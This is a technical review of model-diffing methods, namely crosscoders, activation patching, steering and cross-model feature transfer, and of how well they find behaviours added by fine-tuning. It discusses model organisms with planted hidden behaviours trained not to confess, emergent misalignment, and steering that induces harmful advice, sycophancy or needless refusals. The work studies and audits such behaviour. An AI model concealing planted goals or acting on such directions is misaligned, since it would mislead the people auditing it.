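Model organisms are harder to diff than ordinary chat models because narrow fine-tuning changes the activations very little. The BatchTopK crosscoder that found 134 chat-only features in Gemma found none after medical fine-tuning. But organisms are easier in other respects. They usually have one dominant new behaviour, whereas ordinary post-training changes so many things that a shortlist of three features would cover few of them. The researcher also knows which behaviour to look for and can recognise weak evidence of it.

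The method of planting also matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They trained the model on either chats that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it, then used one of two kinds of training against confessing. An AI investigator had ten guesses at the behaviour of each of the 56 resulting models.

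The investigator did best with a tool that generates varied openings for the model to continue. With it, the investigator identified the behaviour in 87% or 83% of runs on models trained on documents, depending on how the models had been trained not to confess. The overall rate was 58%, which implies only about 31% for models trained on demonstrations. Two of the ten organisms in the Delta-Crosscoder test learned from synthetic documents, so their behaviours may be easier to identify.

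The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe examine one model at a time, so their results with sparse autoencoders don't apply to crosscoders. But the 56 models would make a good test set for model diffing, because they share a starting model and each behaviour appears in four versions. The team also found that tools which reveal useful evidence on their own often fail to help the investigator. Similarly, a crosscoder could recover a feature without the investigator realising what it means.

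Other work evaluates model diffing without planting known differences in the models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, note that the field has no established evaluation criteria and propose scoring reported differences on how well they generalise and how interesting and abstract they are. By these criteria, an improved method that has a language model describe the differences performs about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. These scores can be used to rank the differences a method reports, but not to measure how many it misses.

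A more realistic test could plant several behaviours of different strengths during an ordinary post-training run, and train a second model on the same data without the planted examples. Comparing the first model with the base model would show how many planted behaviours a crosscoder misses among the other changes. Comparing the two post-trained models would give a better count of false alarms, since they should differ only in the planted behaviours, their side effects and chance variation between training runs.

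## Patching features from one model into the other

Tests with planted differences show what a crosscoder can find, but not whether an ordinary chat model uses the features a crosscoder assigns to it. Patching tests this by changing activations during a forward pass and measuring the effect on the output. Minder and colleagues took activations from Gemma 2 2B's base model, converted some of the features in them to their chat form, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. If the chat model uses those features, converting them should bring its predictions closer to normal.

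The experiment has four steps:

1. Both models read the same conversation up to layer 13, and the crosscoder computes each feature's activation from the two models' activations.
2. For a chosen set $S$ of features, the researchers remove the base model's version of each feature from the base activation and add the chat model's version.
3. The chat model's remaining layers process the result and predict the next token at every position.
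4. The researchers compare these predictions with those the chat model makes from its own activations.

The 512 conversations already included the chat model's responses, so the hybrid only had to predict the next token of an existing answer.

The measure of closeness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $t$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

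The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Suppose the first word of the chat model's answer to a harmful request is "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the hybrid assigns 0.5 to each. If $p$ is the chat model's distribution and $q$ is the hybrid's, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.37$.

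### The missing base term

The formula for the patched activation is

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Equation 5 in the published paper adds only $f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$, without subtracting the base direction. This is probably a misprint. With all features in $S$, the printed formula would add the chat model's whole reconstruction on top of the base activation, and everything the models share would appear twice. The paper describes the patch with all features as the chat reconstruction plus the base error, which requires subtracting the base directions. The preprint prints the difference, and a footnote in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also uses it. (The footnote takes the difference between complete reconstructions, so it also exchanges the two decoder biases, which the sum over features leaves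 out.)

The two formulas give nearly the same result for a feature with almost no base direction. But only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features that Minder and colleagues patched are chat-only. The others have longer base directions, so the missing term would matter.

To illustrate the main comparisons in one dimension, suppose the base activation is 2 and the chat activation is 5. The crosscoder reconstructs them as 1.5 and 4, leaving errors of 0.5 and 1.

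| Comparison | What the chat model's later layers receive | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No features | Base activation | 2 |
| All features | Chat reconstruction + base error | 4.5 |
| Error only | Base reconstruction + chat error | 2.5 |
| Normal chat model | Chat activation | 5 |

The formula without the base term would give 6 for all features, which overshoots the normal value.

### Results for all features and for ranked halves

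With no features patched, the KL divergence averaged 0.482 over full responses and 1.69 over the second to tenth tokens. It is probably larger at the start because the opening words determine what kind of answer follows, and after that both models are continuing the same text. Minder and colleagues describe these figures as the divergence between the base and chat models. But the later layers in their experiment always come from the chat model, so the figures only reflect differences that arise in the first half of the network.

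Patching all features reduced the KL by 59% over full responses, to about 0.20 given the baselines above, and by 78% over those nine early tokens, to about 0.37. So the crosscoder captures much of the information the chat model's later layers use, especially at the start of a response.

To test whether a feature's score predicts its importance, Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder and patched the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half by norm reduced the KL on the early tokens by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling identified the features with the larger effect, most clearly on the early tokens, but ranking by norm did not.

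Ranking features by norm score was harder in the L1 crosscoder because all 3,176 of its features were chat-only and scored between 0.9 and 1, while the BatchTopK scores covered a wider range. The patch formula also gives features in the top half of the BatchTopK list an advantage. If a feature's two directions are parallel and the chat direction has length 1, the difference to add has length 0.9 when the base direction has length 0.1, but only 0.5 when the base direction has length 0.5. Features that rank higher therefore tend to change the activation more, whatever they represent. The result still shows that the score is useful for finding influential groups of features. It does not show that chat-only features cause half of the difference, because at most 134 of the 1,588 features in the top half were chat-only.

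### Why false chat-only features make the match worse

There is a simple reason why Latent Scaling should predict the results for the L1 crosscoder. Suppose the chat model contains a concept at size 1 and the base model contains it at size $\nu$ on the same tokens, but the crosscoder has given the feature no base direction. Before the patch, the base activation is $1-\nu$ short of the chat activation. The patch adds the full chat contribution, for a total of $1+\nu$, so the activation is now too large by $\nu$. If everything else stays the same, the patch brings the activation closer to normal only when

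$$\nu<\frac{1}{2}$$

A feature with a ratio of 0.1 reduces the distance from 0.9 to 0.1. A concept that is equally strong in both models needs no correction, and patching it doubles its strength. Latent Decoupling can cause this, because the base model's version of the concept remains in the activation when the chat version is added.

Patching can expose false chat-only features, but it is less independent of Latent Scaling than it seems, because a low ratio already implies that the patch will move the activation towards the chat model's. Patching adds evidence that the chat model's later layers respond to the change. Patching a large set of features can also hide individual failures, since the useful features may outweigh the harmful ones.

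### The part the crosscoder doesn't explain

The error-only comparison gives the chat model the base reconstruction plus the chat error. This would help little if the crosscoder had captured everything relevant, but over full responses the error closed at least as much of the gap as the features did. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the error and the crosscoder's features each recovered about 60% of the gap.

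These percentages can add up to more than 100% because KL isn't a simple distance. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the output. Suppose the features and the error each account for half of the distance to normal, in the same direction. Patching either one leaves half the distance and a quarter of the KL, so each appears to recover 75%. If their effects are equally large but perpendicular, each recovers 50%. Two results of 60% therefore suggest that the features and the error contribute about equally and that their effects partly overlap. (The approximation is rough for large divergences, so it fits full responses better than the first few tokens.)

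Much remains in the error even though the BatchTopK crosscoder explains about 88% of the variance in held-out activations, because the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version is also a small part of the total variance. An error that is small compared with the activation can therefore be large compared with the difference. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which traces how adapted prompts change a language model's internal states, reports the same problem with sparse autoencoders. In early layers, the reconstruction error was sometimes larger than the change the autoencoder was supposed to describe.

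A concept may also be split between a feature and the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Patching the feature then restores only part of the concept, so a weak effect is poor evidence that the chat model doesn't use the concept.

Crosscoder features selected by their ratio recover much less than the full set. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, crosscoder features with $\nu$ below 0.3 or 0.6 recovered only around 10–20% of the KL gap. The difference autoencoder's features recovered over 40% with the 0.3 cut-off and about 60% with the 0.6 cut-off. It had more features below each cut-off, but a small version with 2,304 features still recovered 37% and 55%. The full difference autoencoder's error recovered 30% of the gap, less than the crosscoder's error did.

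### Chat markers carry much of the difference

Of the chat-only BatchTopK features, 40% are active mainly on chat markers, which Minder and colleagues call template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations on markers. To find out how much of the behavioural difference depends on these positions, the researchers inserted the chat model's complete activation at every marker and left the base activation everywhere else.

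The KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses, about 50% below the baseline of 0.482, and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens, about 70% below the baseline of 1.69. The early reduction is close to the 78% from patching all features at every position, even though a short conversation contains only a handful of markers. The later layers must be passing information from the markers to the tokens that follow through attention, which lets each token use earlier ones. Minder and colleagues left out the first token of the response because the prompt ends with a marker. The chat model would predict that token from an already correct activation, so its KL would be almost zero.

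This patch inserts complete activations, including the part that the crosscoder can't reconstruct, so it doesn't show that marker features are responsible for the 70%. It also doesn't show what information the markers carry. The chat model may use them to store a summary of the request, such as whether to refuse it. But the base model often handles the markers badly, so the patch may mostly be correcting how it processes the format.

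A constant patch would help separate these explanations. For each type of marker, the researcher would insert the chat model's average activation over many other conversations, which carries information about the format but not about the current request. If this also reduced the early KL by about 70%, the original reduction would mostly come from the format. The same control works for a single feature, by replacing its activation at a marker with its average there. If the feature really detects harmful requests, it should then lose most of its effect.

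### From 1,588 features to one

Patching the top half of the BatchTopK list reduced the early KL by about 0.85, an average of 0.0005 per feature. This average doesn't show the effect of any particular feature. It's possible that twenty features produced nearly all of the reduction, hundreds had no effect, and others made the match worse. To claim that the chat model uses its false-information feature, for example, a researcher has to patch that feature separately.

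There are two ways to do this. Let $D_S$ be the KL after patching the set $S$. Adding feature $j$ alone reduces the KL by

$$D_{\varnothing}-D_{\{j\}}$$

and leaving it out of a larger set increases the KL by

$$D_{S\setminus\{j\}}-D_S$$

The two results can differ a lot. If two features each cover half the distance to normal and KL grows with the square of the distance, adding one of them alone removes 75% of the KL. Leaving it out of the pair restores only 25%. Both figures are correct, so a claim about a feature's share of the difference needs to specify which test produced it. If several features are redundant, leaving one out may have no effect, although adding it alone would reduce the KL.

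Averaging over all tokens would also hide rare features, because a feature active on one token in a thousand can completely change the response there but barely affect the average. It makes more sense to measure the KL at the tokens where the feature is active and at those that follow. *SAE on activation differences* instead starts by selecting tokens where the base and chat models' predictions differ strongly. It then estimates how much each feature of a difference autoencoder would narrow that gap if added to the base activation. This finds candidates efficiently, but they still need testing on new conversations, since choosing the largest estimated effects also favors features that scored high by chance.

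The experiment by Minder and colleagues has no matched random sets either. A feature can change the output more if it is active often or adds a long vector. In the L1 crosscoder, they found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a feature's error ratio and how often it is active. A positive correlation means that features with low ratios tend to be active less often, which would make their larger effect more impressive. But Minder and colleagues connect it to a bias towards frequent model-specific features, which would imply a negative correlation. Whichever sign is correct, comparing the halves does not separate the effect of chat-specificity from that of frequency.

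A better comparison would draw many random features or sets with similar activation frequencies and similar lengths of the added vector

$$f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

and check whether the candidate reduces the KL more than nearly all of them. Two further controls keep the feature's own statistics. Replacing its direction with a random one of equal length tests whether the direction matters. Moving its activations to other tokens tests whether it has to be active at the right moment.

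### The reverse patch

In the experiment above, the later layers always belong to the chat model, so the result doesn't show whether the base model's later layers could use the same feature. A reverse patch tests this by running the rest of the base model on activations from the chat model. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines the procedure for a base model and a specialised version of it. Both models read the same input, and the researcher inserts one component's activation from the specialised model into the base model. If the specialised behaviour appears, that activation was enough to produce it without any change to the base model's later layers.

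For a chat-specific feature, the two directions of patching have four possible combinations of results:

| Chat model's later layers respond | Base model's later layers respond | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning changed when or how strongly the feature is active, and the base model could already use it |
| Yes | No | The later layers learned to use the feature during fine-tuning |
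| No | Yes | The base model can use the direction, but the chat model no longer does |
| No | No | The feature has no detectable causal role in these conversations |

If the base model responds to the patched feature, its later layers can already use that direction, which is evidence against a completely new mechanism. This wouldn't prove that the base model ever produces the feature itself.

Patching a few dimensions from the fine-tuned model into the base model can recover most of the fine-tuned performance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), replacing the base model's layer-18 activation along 16 directions in which the two models differed recovered about 91–94% of it. Replacing the activation's coordinates in a plane that had Fourier structure raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Directions that look meaningful can thus matter much less than directions chosen only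 because the models differ along them. The 16 directions were patched together, so the result doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also describes a rough version of the reverse patch for Gemma 2 2B, replacing the base model's layers with the chat model's one after another. With half of the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but described itself as trained by OpenAI. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only after layers 20 to 25 were replaced. The researchers suggest that the chat layers represented "I am a chatbot" and the remaining base layers turned this into the most familiar chatbot, ChatGPT. This is an informal observation about whole layers, but it suggests that the base model can already use some of what the chat model represents halfway through.

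The experiment doesn't test whether a feature is necessary either. To do that, a researcher would start from the normal chat activation and replace one feature with its base version,

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x)-f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

then let the chat model continue. This also keeps the rest of the activation normal, which a patched base activation doesn't.

### Hybrid activations may be unnatural

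A hybrid activation combines parts that never occur together in either model. In the chat model, for example, a refusal feature might always appear with features for a harmful request and a cautious tone, but the patch adds it to a base activation that may contain neither. The chat model's later layers never received such a combination during training, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work.

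Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example of how combining individually natural coordinates can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the circle's rightmost point and the second from its topmost point gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. They also found experimentally that three common interventions produce unnatural activations. One was replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, so even the patch with all features probably isn't entirely natural.

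Such a shift can be harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect the later layers. But it can also activate pathways that normal inputs never reach, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. If adding a feature reduces the KL, the researcher can safely claim that this change to the activation can affect the chat model's output, but needs more evidence to claim that the chat model normally uses the feature this way.

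The no-feature baseline has the same problem, since a base activation is unusual input for the chat model's later layers. A patch might reduce the KL divergence just by making the activation more typical of the chat model. Patching in matched random directions would reveal some of this effect, but a direction common to most chat activations would be a stricter control.

Researchers can also measure the damage from reconstruction alone by replacing an activation with its own reconstruction, without transferring anything from another model. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, this changed the task score by at most 0.014, but average agreement with the original outputs was as low as 87% in one condition. Individual answers can therefore change even when the score barely does.

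*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, includes a check for unnatural activations. It fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to ordinary activations, then measures how far the patched activation $a$ is from them:

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the library flags activations with a distance above 2, and treats them as suspicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. A distance cut-off of 2 is too low for a complete Gemma activation, which has 2,304 dimensions, because a typical draw from the fitted distribution has a distance of about $\sqrt{2{,}304}=48$. A better check would compare the hybrid with held-out activations from the chat model, and count a feature's effect only where the hybrid falls within their usual range.

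## Steering both models and testing transfer

To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, then reads the result. This requires only the direction, whereas patching transfers activations that one of the models produced on the same text. A feature's effect is much easier to recognise in generated text than in a change in KL divergence, but steering can also produce effects that have little to do with how the model normally works.

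### Adding a direction and removing a feature

Steering with feature $j$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the activation at every token to

$$h'(x)=h(x)+\alpha\,m_j\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction in the model that generates the text and $m_j$ sets the scale. Jiralerspong and Bricken set $m_j$ to the feature's highest activation in the training data, so a strength of 1 adds the feature at its natural maximum. A negative strength subtracts the direction.

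Ablation removes only what the feature contributes:

$$h'(x)=h(x)-f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Ablation changes nothing on a token where the feature is inactive, but negative steering still pushes the activation away from $d_j$, perhaps to a value that the model never reaches by itself. If a behaviour disappears under ablation, the model probably used the feature to produce it, but if it disappears only under negative steering, the unusual activation may be the cause. Kassem and colleagues list ablation among their checks, but the interventions they describe all add or subtract a direction.

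Positive steering adds the feature on tokens where it would normally be zero. As with patching, an effect therefore shows only that later layers respond to the direction, not that the model normally activates the feature in such situations.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model says that it has no thoughts or feelings, and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then added multiples of its direction while the model answered questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient. (The activations at that layer have an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts they used to set the scale.)

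| Multiple of the direction added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding the disclaimer direction at +500 replaced the disclaimer in many answers with musings about contemplation and introspection. If the direction caused disclaimers, adding it should have produced more of them. The label correctly describes when the feature is active, but not what adding it does.

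### Controls for a steering effect

Testing both signs and several strengths is the simplest control. Someone who tried only −500 in the example above would have seen a modest drop in disclaimers and probably accepted the label.

Strong steering can also damage the text, so each strength needs a coherence score. Common detectors, which look for repeated words and very short outputs, flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. But only 12 of those answers had a normal variety of vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 without steering. Steering with a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B did less damage. Subtracting its direction made the model write every answer as "we", and 89% of the answers passed the same vocabulary and repetition test. Low probability under the unsteered model is not a reliable sign of damage, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that genuine changes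 of style also make text improbable.

Steering with random directions of equal length tests whether any sufficiently large change would have the same effect. When the researchers subtracted three features at once from Qwen, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of their content, such as "Vc. 100+" in a soup recipe. With 50 random directions of about the same size, this happened in only 6 of 2,400 answers, although those directions did reduce the variety of vocabulary by about a third.

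Random directions are a weak control because they are nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses. Other features from the same dictionary are a stricter control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted five other sets of three features, matched for combined length and active on ordinary prompts. None of the 360 answers contained the codes, although the standard detectors flagged 8% to 54% of them as degenerate, compared with 4% for the original set. The original features were therefore distinctive in the kind of damage they caused rather than the amount.

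For a candidate model-specific feature, the control is a set of shared features, matched in the same way as for patching. If the shared features steer the model just as well, the candidate's effect is not evidence that it is specific to one model.

Steering on unrelated prompts shows whether a direction imposes its topic everywhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding one feature put its vocabulary about AI and science into 50–80% of answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres, and most of the answers remained well formed. The model doesn't need that feature to explain how to change a tyre, so adding a feature can influence answers that the model normally produces without it.

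The judge, whether a person or a language model, should also not know which answers came from steering, because a judge who expects a certain topic is more likely to find it. Mixing the steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered in random directions hides which answers came from which condition. It also measures how often the judge sees an effect where there is none.

### How reliably dictionary features steer

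Published examples tend to be the clearest ones, so estimating a success rate requires a random sample. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) randomly samples 300 active features from each single-model dictionary and steers those that have a valid written explanation, using three prompts per feature. GPT-5.1 then compares each steered answer with the unsteered one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that both relate equally to the expected concept and 4 or 5 counts as a success. Every feature is steered at the same strength, which is probably too weak to affect some answers and strong enough to disrupt others.

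A wrong label can also make a useful feature look like a failure. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that sparse autoencoders steer poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they steer much better when researchers choose each feature's label from labelled datasets instead of asking a language model to describe it. Even then, steering did not fully match prompting the model to include the concept. Crosscoder features usually get their labels from a language model that reads the examples that activate them most, so some features that fail a steering test may have an effect the test did not measure.

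### Steering Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models with each of their two main ideological features, alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and American exceptionalism in Llama. They used 30 prompts per feature and a range of strengths, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for ideology and for coherence. The judge received only the prompt and the answer, not the steering strength.

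Both features had strong effects in their own model, at strengths where the text remained coherent, and almost none in the other. Qwen's rating for American exceptionalism stayed at 20%, the lowest possible score on a five-point scale converted to percentages. When the researchers steered the models on questions about other countries, Qwen began to write about the Chinese Communist Party and Llama about American superiority. This makes it less likely that the features represent propaganda or national pride in general.

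Adding the Chinese feature moved Qwen towards official positions, and subtracting it made Qwen answer more directly on subjects it otherwise avoids. Subtracting the American feature had no interpretable effect, so there is less reason to think Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

The lack of an effect in the other model is harder to interpret. The crosscoder in this experiment gives an exclusive feature no direction in the other model, so the researchers had to get one another way. Their written protocol only covers steering the feature's own model, but they presumably used the linear map described below. If that map fails, it produces an essentially arbitrary direction, and steering with it would also leave Qwen's opinion of the United States unchanged.

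A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen, shows why the rating has to match the claim. Adding one GPT-OSS feature made the model refuse harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a sandwich recipe. Subtracting it made the model refuse fewer requests for copyrighted text, but the answers became much less coherent and were usually invented. The feature affects whether the model refuses but does not give it access to an accurate copy of the text.

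### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken also developed a score for whether a feature's effect carries over to the other model. It works as follows:

1. Train a map from model A's activations to model B's, and another in the opposite direction, using paired activations and no crosscoder. The loss penalises squared error, and also any failure to recover the original activation after mapping it there and back. This technique is called model stitching.
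2. Apply the map to the feature's direction in model A to get a direction for model B.
3. Steer A with the original direction and B with the mapped one, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and strengths from 0 to 10.
4. Discard the feature if a language model finds no clear effect in model A.
5. Have the language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

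The researchers started with 500 features per category. Most of the exclusive features from the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder scored close to 5. Among the standard crosscoder's features with the most extreme norms, scores had two peaks, and many more features scored 1. This supports the claim that reserving features for each model isolates features that transfer less well. The comparison even favours the standard crosscoder in one respect, because the researchers took its 500 most extreme features per model but sampled the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder's exclusive features at random.

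The score is less convincing for individual features. All the ideological features with clear steering effects scored 5, but so did Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for installing Linux software and the Django web framework. These come from a random sample of top-scoring features. Qwen very likely has some representation of hiking trails, and Llama very likely has some representation of Django.

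Some of the error comes from the ratings. The researchers checked 25 ratings by hand. Even if they agreed with all 25, the judge's true error rate could be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The judge was also not blind to which answers came from the transferred feature. In one published example, it gave the highest similarity rating because both models kept returning to the word "problem", although Qwen did so only in text that no longer formed sentences.

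### What a failed transfer can mean

Jiralerspong and Bricken treat a score of 5 as strong evidence of exclusivity, because even a directly trained map could not transfer the effect. But training minimises the map's average error, and a rare concept contributes little to an average. Suppose both models represent a concept on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at size $a$, and overlapping concepts add unrelated variation with variance $\sigma^2$ along its direction in model A. If the map could use only that coordinate, least squares would multiply it by

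$$\frac{p(1-p)a^2}{p(1-p)a^2+\sigma^2}$$

where 1 would be a perfect translation. With $a=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, this gives:

| Share of tokens with the concept | Part of the direction that survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |

A real map can use other coordinates to cancel some of the overlap, and the penalty on round-trip error discourages it from shrinking directions. But the map can't separate every concept if the model has more concepts than dimensions. Lengthening the mapped vector doesn't solve this, because it also amplifies the translations of the overlapping concepts. A feature for a narrow political topic could therefore fail to transfer even though the other model has a good counterpart.

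Some loss is unavoidable when mapping from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS. DeepSeek's activations have 1,216 more dimensions than GPT-OSS's, so every linear map between them in this direction sends at least that many dimensions to zero. A random direction loses about 30% of its squared length this way. The map may also work less well between unrelated models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), the source of the technique, tested only models from the same family with the same tokenizer, and trained its maps on general internet text.

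The paper's formula for the mapped direction, $Wd+b$, may introduce a further error. The map turns an activation $h$ into $Wh+b$, so adding $s\,d$ to $h$ changes the result by $s\,Wd$, and $b$ cancels out. If the code uses the published formula, steering with any transferred feature also adds $s\,b$, which has nothing to do with the feature. In three of the five published examples, Qwen ends up repeating phrases about "the user", whatever the feature stands for. The added $b$ could explain this, but it may just be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. Steering Qwen with $b$ alone would help distinguish these explanations.

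Two models steered at high strengths may respond differently for reasons unrelated to the concept, because both are pushed far outside their normal range. In one example, Llama writes normally at strength 3, describes floating islands at 5 and produces nonsense at 7. If strength has its usual meaning in the paper, 5 is five times the feature's natural maximum. The examples for the two main ideological features use strengths between 0.5 and 2, so this objection applies less to them.

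### Shared features as a positive control

A shared feature has a direction in each model, so a researcher can find out why a transfer failed by steering the second model once with its own direction and once with the direction mapped from the first model. If only the second model's own direction reproduces the effect, the mapping caused the failure. If neither does, the second model may respond differently to the concept, or the feature may not really be shared.

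Jiralerspong and Bricken also scored 500 shared features from each crosscoder and found almost identical distributions. This makes it unlikely that the judge gave higher exclusivity scores to the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder's features across the board. To test the map itself, the important number is how many shared features score 5. Suppose 20% of them do, and so do 60% of the supposedly exclusive features. If truly exclusive features always score 5 and the rest fail to transfer as often as shared ones, the truly exclusive share $q$ follows from

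$$0.6=q+0.2(1-q)$$

so $q=0.5$. One in six of the top-scoring features would then be a false positive. If the shared features had a failure rate of 50%, $q$ would fall to 0.2 and two thirds of the top scores would be false. The shared features therefore need to be about as rare as the exclusive ones, because the map probably loses rare directions more often.

### Transferring persona vectors

Before looking for differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the crosscoder had aligned the two models at all. They took three persona vectors from Llama, which are directions for being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination that come from a method without any dictionary. To translate a vector $v$, they chose the ten shared features whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity $w_i$ with it and averaged those features' Qwen directions:

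$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the same length as $v$. The sycophantic vector produced very similar flattery in both models. The hallucination vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative.

No single feature had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the transfer depended on combining features. This is good evidence that at least some shared features play similar roles in both models. The evidence is less clear for hallucination. The ten features closest to its vector include ones for formal prose, corporate language and numbered lists, but none for saying false things. A small model might invent prize winners under many kinds of steering, so steering with ten random shared features would have been a useful control. The experiment also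 doesn't validate the exclusivity score, because it uses the crosscoder's directions rather than the separately trained map. Sending the same three vectors through that map would test it directly.

Kassem and colleagues used persona vectors to check what a feature means. Of about 18,000 features in a Qwen model with emergent misalignment, the one that controlled the misaligned behaviour was also the most similar to the persona vectors. The cosine similarity was only about 0.17, which is far more than chance would produce but leaves 97% of the feature's squared length unexplained by the persona vector.

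### Steering the model before fine-tuning

The activation spaces of a model and its fine-tuned version have nearly the same coordinates, so a researcher can steer both with the same vector, without a map between them. Kassem and colleagues steered both models this way with features found by their Delta-Crosscoder. The models they called "base" were mostly ordinary chat models that had not yet undergone the narrow fine-tuning.

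Adding the direction often made the base model show the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said they do not, but with the baking feature added it said they do. The feature for the Kansas vote had a similar effect. In the models with emergent misalignment, one direction made the base model give harmful advice, and another raised or lowered the refusal rate in both models.

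Jiralerspong and Bricken count the absence of an effect in the other model as evidence that a feature is exclusive. Here, adding the direction changes behaviour in the expected way in both models, which shows that the direction has a causal role. But as with the reverse patch, the base model's response suggests that fine-tuning made use of an existing direction rather than creating a new one. If only the fine-tuned model could use the direction, adding it to the base model should have had little more effect than adding a random one.

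The preference for cats is a partial exception. On unrelated prompts, steering with its direction made the base model mention dogs, cats and dolphins. When asked about its favourite animal, the base model expressed affection for elephants as well as cats. The direction seems to mean "animals" in the base model, so the specific preference for cats probably depends on something else that changed during fine-tuning.

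Adding the direction to the base model strongly induced misalignment, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model was less effective at suppressing the behaviour. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the direction mainly amplifies harmful responses. Another explanation is that several directions contribute. A larger dictionary split the effect among about six features, each of which could steer the model, so subtracting only one may leave much of the cause in place.

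The added vector might also bypass most of the base model's later layers, since part of it reaches the output layer directly through the residual stream and can make words such as "cake" or "oven" more likely. Multiplying the direction by the output weights would measure this direct effect. Endorsement of a false claim needs a different control, because the vector might only make the model more agreeable. If the baking direction also leads the base model to accept false claims about chemistry or history, it doesn't specifically represent the planted belief.

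## Linking a feature to a difference in behaviour

A feature can steer a model strongly without explaining why that model behaves differently from another. Most of the exclusive features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found capture no meaningful behavioural difference. In their screen-and-verify procedure, a language model picks the features that sound important, and the researchers then steer with those features and rate the models' answers. The table shows how many features remained after each stage in their two comparisons.

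| Model | Reserved features | Active | Active and interpretable | Flagged as important | Presented with a clear steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,553 | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6,553 | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B | 6,533 | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,533 | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

Eight of the 1,063 flagged features (0.8%) appeared in the main results. This count is slightly generous, because one of the eight, a GPT-OSS feature for being ChatGPT, made the model mention the name reliably only after the text had become incoherent. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, also warns that only a small fraction of the thousands of features may correspond to meaningful risks.

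The eight features are the clearest examples, not a complete tally of tests, so the 0.8% does not estimate how many exclusive features matter. The flagging also selects for harmful content rather than for a difference between models. Claude Opus 4.1 read the ten texts that activated a feature most strongly and judged whether the feature related to harmful content, such as violence, censorship or medical misinformation, and its instructions included nothing about the other model. A feature for violence therefore passes this filter even though both models have learned about violence. A feature that makes one model's answers twice as long would probably fail. Two thirds of the flagged Llama features concern sexual content or violence.

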